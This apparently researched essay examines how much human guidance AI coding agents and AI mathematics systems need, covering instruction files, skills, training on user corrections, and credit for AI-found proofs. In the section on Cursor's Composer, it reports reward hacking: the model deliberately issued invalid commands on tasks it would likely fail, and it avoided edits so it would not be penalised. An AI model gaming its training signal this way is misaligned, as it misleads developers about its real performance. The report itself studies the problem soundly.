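A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each action has some chance of raising a question that the agent's instructions don't settle, so that the user has to step in. If the chance is one in five, the agent takes five actions on average between messages, and if it is one in 12, the agent takes 12. A user who answered nearly six in ten of these questions in advance would raise the average from five to 12 without any change to the agent. The engineer did something like this when she listed the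 database tables to leave alone. Her list prevented some interventions, so anyone who judged the agent's autonomy by counting interventions would credit the agent for her instructions.

The raw figures exaggerate the effect, because experts also do different kinds of work. When the company compared sessions with the same task type, task value, month and model family, each step up the five-point scale was associated with only 9% more actions per message. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions per message, instead of 140%. In the simple model, answering about three in ten questions in advance would be enough to produce that difference.

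A long run can also mean that the user has given very little guidance. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept most of the execution decisions. The number of actions alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent had a thorough brief or few instructions.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, tested the value of complete instructions by keeping the tasks and models the same. In one condition, the agent received a full specification at the start and worked alone. In the other, another language model played the user, in a role based on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers. It began with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and revealed the requirements one at a time. The agents solved the following shares of 75 tasks:

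| Model | Full instructions at the start | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two best models solved about twice as many tasks when nobody spoke to them during the run. In those runs, they had a specification that described the whole problem and the interfaces the finished code needed. Humans therefore still steered these runs a lot, but only before they started.

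The 24-point loss reflects both missing information and the agents' trouble in handling a long conversation, so it doesn't measure the effect of framing alone. In some failed runs, the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement. When requirements came gradually, the agents also had to remember earlier messages, and forgetting one was among the most common causes of failure. Real users face both problems when they start with a vague request.

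### Unused ability or work held up by users

In February, Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. It cites the fall in staff interventions and the increasing length of the longest runs. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped when new models came out, but it rose steadily. The company infers that users were also learning to trust models that could already do more.

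It also notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, far longer than almost any turn in practice. But it acknowledges that the two can't be compared directly, because an agent may finish in minutes a task that takes a person hours.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar arguments. These companies profit when people delegate more, but the survey by Wu and colleagues also offers some support. Average differences between 11 activities, from planning to testing, explained 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers reported granting, while differences between developers explained 28%. If developers held agents back only where agents were weak, autonomy should have depended mainly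 on the type of work. Some of the more cautious developers are probably leaving an agent's ability unused. Others may work on projects where mistakes do more harm, and the survey left most of the variation unexplained.

The same facts also fit a less flattering view of the agents, that their work succeeds because users guide and correct it. Runs would also get steadily longer if users were learning to write better instructions. In that case, longer runs would partly result from more steering, done at an earlier stage where nobody counts it. The breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found also make it risky to assume that users could safely stop watching, since an agent that ignores a clear instruction won't necessarily ask for help. Anthropic's own account is compatible with this view, because it describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

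To choose between these views, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without the corrections, but corrections made to one agent are hard to replay with another. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, got round this by turning 109 recorded sessions into tasks with a simulated user, which works from the original developer's goals and intervenes only when the new agent's work calls for it. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is better evidence that steering is declining than trends in everyday use. But the researchers kept only 1% of the sessions they started with, choosing ones with clear goals and checkable outcomes. Their comparison also doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have completed without the simulated user's corrections.

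How much help an agent needs may also depend on who is using it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 sessions with five models, again with simulated users, and found that the best model varied with how users specified and developed their requests. When 16 people saw their own sessions replayed, 14 changed their ranking of the models.

Some corrections may not need a person. *Wink* (2026) describes a program that monitors a coding agent, detects when it departs from its instructions and gives it guidance for returning to them. The developers have tried it in a setting with thousands of programmers. In one case, the agent had ignored an instruction to use a particular review tool, and it complied after the monitor intervened. A program can make this kind of correction when the instruction is already in the log, but it can't supply a missing fact that only the user knows.

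The reasons for interrupting Claude Code suggest that both views are partly right. About 14% of interruptions came from users who had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and many of them could presumably have let the agent continue. The 32% that supplied missing context or a correction are more likely to have been necessary, although a better agent might have asked the user first. But interruptions are only about a tenth of the objections Baumann and colleagues counted, and nobody has sorted the rest by whether the agent could have managed without them.

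## Turning user corrections into instructions and training data

A correction typed into a chat normally affects only that session, so the user may have to repeat it the next day. But users can save corrections in a file for later sessions, and companies can train models on them. The agent may then get things right without anybody stepping in, either because the model has learned from the corrections or because it is following instructions that somebody saved.

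Suppose a project contains files that a program generates from a template. If an agent edits one directly, the next build overwrites the change. A developer catches the agent doing this and types "never edit the generated files", which the log records as an intervention. Later she adds the same words to the project's standing instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent stops making the mistake and she stops intervening, but anyone can still find her rule in the instructions. Finally, the company that makes the agent trains its next model on sessions like hers. If the training works, the new model leaves generated files alone without being told, and no file records where it learned to do so.

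### Instruction files

Coding agents usually look for standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public projects have one, according to Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They built 138 tasks from 12 Python projects with such files. The files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. Such files typically explain how to run the tests, which tools to use and what style to follow. Eight of the 12 also described how the code was organised.

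Four agents attempted the tasks with and without the files. With the developers' files, they solved 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). With files the agents had generated themselves, they solved about 2 points fewer, and the cost rose by 23%. The agents did act on the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

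An agent can therefore follow an instruction without solving more tasks. Obeying "never edit the generated files" can keep the next build from wiping out a change, but tests that only check whether the code works now won't detect that benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues also had an AI agent rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied some of the information the developers' files would have added.

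*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found similar results in a smaller test. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without the instruction file and 56% with it, while OpenAI's Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The near misses are more informative than the pass rates. In those runs, the agents had typically introduced a subtle bug or chosen the wrong design, which no fact in the file would have prevented.

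Instructions can still change how an agent works. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time, though this result comes from only a handful of tasks. As Khatri reports, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (2026) also found shorter runs with instruction files, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The findings may differ partly because some instructions, such as a warning about slow tests, save time, while others, such as a request for more testing, add to it.

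Instruction files don't seem to be the main reason agents succeed on well-specified Python tasks, so a manager who credited the model with those results would be mostly right.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and reference documents. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it opens the rest if the skill looks relevant. A skill therefore suits a long procedure better than a rule like "never edit the generated files", which the agent might break before it opens the folder.

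Skills have a much larger measured effect than instruction files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-selected skills. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The average gain probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which results did not measurably differ between conditions.

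The gains were largest in natural science (29 points) and much smaller in software engineering (12) and mathematics (10). Li and colleagues suggest that models already contain more knowledge of fields that their training data cover well. If so, people no longer have to write down some of this knowledge for the model.

Giving skills to only one model can also reverse a ranking. Using the same harness, GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% of the tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% without them and 67.3% with them. Someone who compared the first two figures without knowing about the skills would wrongly conclude that GLM 5.1 was the better model.

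When agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks, their success rates fell 8 to 12 points below the rates without any skills. Some of those skills contained errors stated confidently, and the agents never opened others. But agents can write better skills if they learn from scored attempts. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies its failed runs, revises the skill, tests the new version and submits it to an independent AI reviewer. It uses the same procedure to improve its own instructions for writing skills. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna succeeded 60.7% of the time with these skills and 56.4% with human-selected ones.

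This is good evidence that people don't always have to write the instructions. People still had to provide tests to score the attempts. If no test checks whether an agent has edited a generated file, the agent is unlikely to discover the developer's rule from its scores.

### Systems that save corrections

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents and found that they often repeated corrections because they rarely saved them. The researchers' system, VibeTrace, tries to save the useful ones in three steps:

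1. A language model judges whether the correction would be useful in other tasks and safe to reuse.
2. It rewrites the correction as a skill that states when it applies, what to change and how to proceed. "Inspect the existing code before editing it" is one example.
3. It estimates whether the new skill is correct and would save time and money, and VibeTrace keeps only the best candidates.

VibeTrace learned skills from 30 tasks and then attempted 20 others, five times each. The success rate rose from 65% to 68%, but that is only three more successes in 100 runs and could be luck. The cost fell by 15.5%. When the benchmark's checker marked an attempt as failed, the agent received a stock hint to look more carefully for the root cause, rather than real feedback from a person. The test therefore doesn't measure how much a developer's specific knowledge would add.

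*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps corrections in several forms. If a developer types "never write to files under config/prod/", Hedwig turns this into a block that the surrounding program enforces, whatever the model tries to do. Hedwig could protect generated files in the same way. If those files then stayed unchanged, that would not show that the model was avoiding them, because the program might be blocking its attempts to edit them.

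Hedwig saves softer advice as text and adds it to the prompt when it seems relevant. It also uses the developer's approvals and refusals to train a small statistical model that decides when to ask for permission. After a few refusals, it asks more often about similar changes, and after several approvals, it asks less often. Hedwig keeps a separate store of what it has learned for each project.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 file changes, using an invented history of a cautious developer's decisions. Another AI model judged that four of the changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in its instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test is tiny,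 but it illustrates that an agent may not follow a rule written in its instruction file.

### How feedback becomes a training signal

Training changes the model itself, so what it learns can persist without any file. The company first has to convert users' behaviour into rewards or comparisons. For example, it can assign a positive reward to an accepted edit and a negative reward to a rejected one. Training then makes actions like the positively rewarded ones more likely.

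A correction can also produce a preference pair, which is two answers to the same request with the better one labeled. In the example, the agent's edit to the generated file is the worse answer and its later edit to the template is the better one. If a user rewords a request and accepts the second result, the company can also treat that result as the better answer to the original wording, so that the model learns to fill in the detail the user had left out. Interruptions are harder to use, since some users interrupt an agent only because they have had enough help. Treating every interruption as a complaint would train the model on false complaints.

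Cursor, which makes a code editor, has explained how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the aim in a simplified example is to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

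0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%.

The model trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

Such signals can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if a phone call interrupted them.

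#### Avoiding corrections without learning from them

Cursor later used a similar method for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting users' responses, updating the model and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. A comparison between versions in real use showed small gains. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

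Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to deliberately issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

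A model trained on complaints about generated files could get fewer complaints by making fewer edits overall. A drop in corrections is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what its users were trying to teach it.

#### Whose corrections companies can use

GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on how people on individual plans used Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. It lists prompts, ratings and suggestions "accepted or modified by you" among the data. Finished code is a poor substitute for such records. A model that GitHub trained to predict edits from completed code changes tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model.

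Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company train on consumer chats and Claude Code sessions if users allow it, and keep that data for five years. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user turns the setting off.

Both policies exclude business customers. If an engineer corrects an agent through her employer's business plan, the correction can be added to the employer's instruction files but shouldn't be used to train the next public model. The companies don't disclose how much the corrections they do collect contribute to their models.

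### Predicting when a user will step in

A model can also learn from when users intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each completing 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Participants could pause the agent or take over. Sometimes they did so to correct a mistake, and sometimes because they had only just realised what they wanted, such as a particular brand of toothpaste. The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in.

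Training raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 27B, at predicting user interventions from 23.9% to 85.3%. A program that always predicts "no intervention" would also score 85.3%, because users stepped in at about 15% of the test steps.

The F1 score for interventions is more informative. It combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. It rose only from 0.264 to 0.302. A score for good timing improved more, from 0.187 to 0.303, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.293 without this training.

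Guo and colleagues also built a version of the agent that asks for help when the model expects the user to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than an earlier group of 20 had rated the original. Only four people had used both versions, and nobody was randomly assigned to either. The researchers collected opinions and didn't report whether people completed their tasks more successfully.

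Even a perfect predictor of this kind would replace only part of the user's steering. It would predict when to pause, such as before buying toothpaste, but the user would still have to name the brand.

### When the credit belongs to the model

If a model leaves generated files alone in projects it has never seen, it has acquired a real ability and deserves credit for it, even though the ability came from users' corrections. A programmer who learned the same rule from a colleague gets credit for following it. But if the model follows the rule only when the developer's instruction file contains it, the credit belongs to both the model and the file. A manager who credits the model alone will be disappointed when another team uses it without the file.

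One way to measure how much a model's success depends on its instruction files, skills and saved rules is to run it on the same tasks without them. In the SkillsBench tests, GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded 66.5% of the time with skills and 46.8% without them, so it kept about 70% of its success rate. In the studies of instruction files, models kept nearly all of their success rate without the files.

The company should also try the model on a new project, because a model can learn one organisation's habits so well that it follows them without the file. Cursor has been exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A model tailored this way might refuse to edit generated files even in a project whose developers generate a file once and then maintain it by hand.

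Both tests have to check whether the agent changed a generated file, since the code may work until the next build overwrites the change. They also have to account for clues in the project, such as a do-not-edit comment at the top of the file. To learn whether users' corrections taught the model the rule, the company would have to compare the model before and after training on them, because the earlier version might already have learned the rule from public code.

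There is less evidence about new projects. VibeTrace's test tasks came largely from the same projects as the tasks it had learned from. Cursor's comparison covered ordinary use, which probably included both familiar and unfamiliar projects, but Cursor didn't publish separate results for the two. It could check whether Composer improved as much on projects that had contributed no training data.

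## Human guidance in mathematics credited to AI

A company can rerun a coding task without the instruction file to see how much the file helped, but mathematicians can seldom do this with an open problem, because once someone publishes a solution, any model with internet access can look it up. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, call research problems "single use" for this reason. Outsiders who want to know how much people contributed to a proof therefore have to rely on records of who did what, and the quality of these records varies widely.

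### Claude's Cycles

*Claude's Cycles* (2026), by the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth, is one of the more detailed records. Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a cube-shaped grid with *m* points along each edge. Three arrows leave every point, one along each dimension, and an arrow that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side. The task is to split all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. For *m* = 3, that means dividing 81 arrows into three tours of 27. Knuth had solved this case and wanted a method for every *m* above 2.

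| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Posed the problem and solved *m* = 3 | Knuth |
| Found solutions for *m* from 4 to 16 | Filip Stappers, a friend of Knuth's |
| Put the general question to Claude | Stappers, in Knuth's wording |
| Found a construction for odd *m* | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tested it for every odd *m* from 3 to 101 | Stappers |
| Proved that it always works | Knuth |
| Checked Knuth's proof by computer | Kim Morrison |
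| Found a program for even *m* from 8 upwards | GPT-5.3-Codex, used by Ho Boon Suan |
| Proved that the program always works | GPT-5.4 Pro, on one prompt from Ho |

Claude worked through 31 explorations. It began with simple formulas and a brute-force search, neither of which worked. In the 15th, it sorted the points into layers so that every arrow led from one layer to the next. Random searches then found solutions for particular small grids, but after the 25th exploration Claude concluded that searching would never give a general rule. In the 30th, it went back to a solution from the 20th and noticed that the choice of direction in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In the 31st, it turned this into a program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, about an hour after the session began.

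The rule for the first of the three tours is short. Call the coordinates *i*, *j* and *k*, each running from 0 to *m* − 1, and let *s* be the remainder when their sum is divided by *m*:

- If *s* = 0, move in the *i* direction when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise in the *k* direction.
- If *s* = *m* − 1, move in the *k* direction when *i* = 0, and otherwise in the *j* direction.
- For any other *s*, move in the *k* direction when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise in the *j* direction.

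Claude had tested its program but had not proved that it always works. Knuth wrote a proof by following the tour through the points with *i* = 0, where he found that *k* rises by 2, wrapping round at *m*, each time *s* returns to 0. When *m* is odd, these steps reach every value of *k*, so the tour visits every point in that slice. The rule fails for even *m* because the steps reach only half of the values. Knuth also worked out that exactly 760 solutions of this general type exist, including the one Claude had found.

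#### What Stappers added

Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on errors, and some of the earlier results were lost. He had told it to document each program before starting the next, but he had to remind it after every two or three programs. These interventions gave Claude no mathematical help, but the reminders may have mattered because the breakthrough came from rereading a result from ten explorations earlier, which Claude might have lost without the notes.

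He had also helped before the run. His solutions for *m* up to 16 made it highly likely that a general method existed, and the question asked Claude to find one, not to decide whether there was one. This helped because a mathematician who doesn't know whether a statement is true has to divide her time between trying to prove it and trying to refute it.

Nobody ran the session without Stappers, so it isn't clear whether Claude needed the reminders. For even *m*, it did need more than reminders. In the first session it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its programs correctly, so Stappers gave up. In a later session of about four hours, he gave Claude a technical hint by suggesting a particular solver. Claude could then find individual solutions within seconds, but it still had no general construction.

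Ho settled the even case with other models. GPT-5.3-Codex produced a program, which Ho tested on every even *m* from 8 to 200 and on some much larger ones. He then asked GPT-5.4 Pro, in a single prompt, to prove that the program always works. The model wrote a 14-page paper, which Ho told Knuth he hadn't edited.

The model worked unaided in that run, with no apparent human correction, but its prompt included a construction that another AI session had found and Ho had tested. The prompt also linked to Knuth's note, which contained a proof of the odd case. Ho's main contribution was noticing that the program needed a proof and giving it to a model that could write one.

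Knuth opens his note by announcing that Claude had solved his problem. But at the time, Claude had found a construction only for odd *m*, and the proof was Knuth's.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng and colleagues suggest a standard way to report such divisions of labour, labelling every AI-assisted result with a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. They developed Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for flaws and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the checking part approves the solution or the agent reaches a preset limit.

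| Letter | Who supplied the core mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | People, with at most a minor contribution from the AI | A paper on decision-making algorithms in which Aletheia improved one bound |
| C | People and the AI, both in essential ways | Lee and Seo's paper on networks of mutually repelling particles |
| A | The AI, without essential human intervention | Feng's paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry |

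The ratings run from 0 (negligible novelty) through 2 (work that a professional journal would publish) to 4 (a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem). The team rated all three examples 2 and none of its results higher.

The letter can be a matter of opinion. The paper on algorithms got an H partly because its human authors could supposedly have supplied Aletheia's bound themselves. Yet the number theorist Carlo Pagano and several colleagues had worked on that bound, and Aletheia's was significantly better than theirs. The paper didn't need the better bound for its application, which makes the H easier to defend, but other mathematicians might have chosen C.

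Level A also allows more human involvement than the word "autonomous" suggests. Feng asked Aletheia one question about eigenweights for each of three families, and it answered all three correctly without help. He then wrote the paper himself, and people also wrote the papers for all of Aletheia's other results. The researchers hold that an author must answer for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only a person can do this. The eigenweights project also grew out of a wider test in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems, so Feng knew where it had already shown promise.

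An interaction card lists the steps in order, says who took each one and links to the original prompts and answers. The card for Lee and Seo's paper records the following:

1. The authors asked for an inequality, and Gemini Deep Think, the model on which Aletheia is built, proved it.
2. They asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas.
3. They worked out the details and devised new, simpler proofs.

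Here the AI supplied the strategy and the mathematicians did the routine work, the reverse of what people often assume. The card records the steering during the work but omits the selection among models. The authors report in a footnote that they had also given the harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful.

Cards still seem more informative than letters. The Defense Science Board rejected levels of autonomy for unmanned vehicles because one mission combines many functions, and a mathematical project does too. Aletheia solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős on its own, which earned an A. People then generalised the result with some help from Deep Think, and the resulting paper earned a C. A card can show both stages, while a single letter for the whole project would hide one.

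Scales can also measure different things. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 for how deeply researchers integrate AI into their work. At level 4, an agent runs experiments for hours or days, and the human role is listed as "Steers, audits". That would probably count as collaboration on the Aletheia scale. Someone who reads that a project reached the highest level of autonomy needs to know which scale the authors used.

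#### An incomplete record

In February 2026, a group of academic mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers they had not yet published. The Aletheia team copied the questions into the agent unchanged and ran it with two models. According to the majority of experts, one run solved four questions and the other solved five. Taking the better answer to each question gives a total of six, so even this clean test included a little selection.

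OpenAI's entry is harder to interpret. OpenAI (2026) thought that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, but people had interacted with its models during the work. The company later added an appendix of examples that "aim to simulate" those interactions. These simulated examples give readers some idea of the style of the guidance, but readers can't use them to determine which hints came before which proofs.

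### Screening 700 Erdős problems

Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. By late 2025, people were regularly announcing that an AI had solved one. Because people don't usually announce failures, Feng and colleagues ran the AI system Aletheia on all 700 problems the site listed as open. The run took a week in December 2025, and checking the answers took longer.

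| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended question | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

Aletheia discarded about 70% of its own attempts, which saved the mathematicians much reading. They still had to grade about 16 answers for every one that addressed the intended question, and 53 for every new solution. A first group narrowed the list, specialists examined the remaining answers, and the team consulted outside experts when it couldn't tell whether a correct answer was new. The team also corrected minor errors in some solutions.

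Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were of no mathematical interest because Aletheia had interpreted the questions in ways that Erdős obviously hadn't meant, which often made them trivial. A specialist notices this kind of mistake at once, but it passes a proof checker.

Nine of the 13 meaningful answers weren't new. In five cases Aletheia itself had found a solution in the literature, and in four it had worked out an answer that people later found in print. One of those four problems was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's school mathematics team. The answer to another appeared as a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question. The count of new solutions fell as people searched further. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) had reduced it to five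 in February, and by March it was four.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include solutions found in the literature and some of the 700 problems weren't really open. Four out of 700, or about 0.6%, is closer to a rate of discovery, but the 700 still includes those problems. The figure is also out of date, because the team found that the model it had used was substantially weaker than the one it had a month or two later. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems that AI solved around that time as low-hanging fruit.

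### Hundreds of results from single prompts

Early in 2026, even people who built these systems made a strong case for the human contribution. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, a set of case studies from that February, describes the models as collaborators, not autonomous researchers. Deep open problems were often solved only after a researcher had guided the model through several rounds, refining the question and narrowing the focus.

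By August, people had a smaller part in finding the proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found all ten arguments. People then worked with the model to write the manuscripts, and the model translated the arguments into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without getting a solution.

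OpenAI was more open about this in October. The manuscripts it released report results on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

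*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Of all the problems it received, the model made at least some progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, too little to run the teams of thousands of agents that OpenAI had used before.

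If nobody intervened between the prompt and the proof, nobody coached the model towards the idea. With hundreds of results, it is no longer plausible that AI needs a mathematician to guide it through research of this kind. The prompts may still have contained hints, such as which way a conjecture would turn out or which technique to try. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check the rest.

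After the run, OpenAI chose what to publish, and readers see 372 problems with results but not the roughly 3,600 without. An audience that sees only the best of ten attempts at a business plan may overrate both the plan and the agent. By contrast, failures on other problems do not reduce the value of a correct proof or the credit for it, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the model will solve her problem.

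For her, even the 9% may be a poor guide, because the rate depends on who picked the problems. Bloom selected 68 of the open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AIs $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean, without help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. OpenAI's October model was a different one and didn't have to write every proof in Lean, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a list a specialist chose for difficulty is a harder test than a very long list where the successes become known only afterwards.

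#### Credit for a discovery

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture held that the number of pairs cannot grow as fast as *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory to build arrangements in which the number does grow that fast. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes the human part as checking, digesting and presenting the result afterwards.

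On the Aletheia scale this would presumably be an A. That rating doesn't cover the choice of problem, which takes some judgement about which problems are important and might now be solvable. But it would be perverse to call the result a human discovery just because people chose the question and checked and presented the answer. A doctoral student still gets credit for a theorem when a supervisor suggests the topic and edits the thesis.

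Authors can also give the AI too much credit. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians have an incentive to exaggerate its role, because an AI discovery attracts more publicity than an ordinary one. Harry Collins described people who repair a machine's work without noticing, but a mathematician who plays down her own part in a proof may know exactly what she did. Publishing the prompts and answers is a partial safeguard, since readers can then check the claim against the conversation.

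### How much checking a computer can take over

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so once a complete Lean proof exists, nobody needs to read the argument to find out whether it is sound. Knuth welcomed Morrison's Lean version of his proof, writing that he had been getting "more errorprone lately".

Until recently, writing a proof in Lean took so much expert labour that few people did it for new research. AI now does much of this work. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini supplied the proof, Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the mathematician acted as "verifier rather than creator". The job can still be enormous. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but the later Lean version is 1.2 million lines, according to the research group Epoch AI, mainly because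 the disproof depends on a deep result that also had to be written in Lean.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's October results. People or other software still have to check the reasoning in the rest. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts, though Leech and colleagues consider this normal for frontier research.

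Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the mathematician's question. If somebody had translated Aletheia's 50 misread problems into Lean with the misreadings intact, Lean would have accepted all 50 proofs. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this takes much less work than reading the proofs, since a statement and its definitions may fit on a page, but it requires someone who knows the subject. If people agree on the formal statement before the run, they need to check it only once, however many models attempt the problem.

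A machine check also doesn't establish whether a result is new or credits the right people. A proof of the problem from the Chinese selection test would pass Lean as easily as a proof of an unsolved problem. Aletheia's developers searched its logs for signs that it had copied the solutions it rediscovered and found none, but they warn that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone being able to tell. They call this "subconscious plagiarism". Disputes over conduct can also arise when the mathematics is correct. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported mathematicians' complaints about how OpenAI had gone about its ten August results, all of which it had formalised in Lean.

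### What is left to people

Moradifam argues that judging which questions matter is central to research and remains a human task. Google DeepMind has built a system around that view. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) note in *AI co-mathematician* that mathematicians working with AI spend considerable effort deciding exactly which problem to pose. When a user asks about the largest sofa that fits round a corner, the system first asks which variant they mean and what sort of result they want. It starts work only after the user approves the goals.

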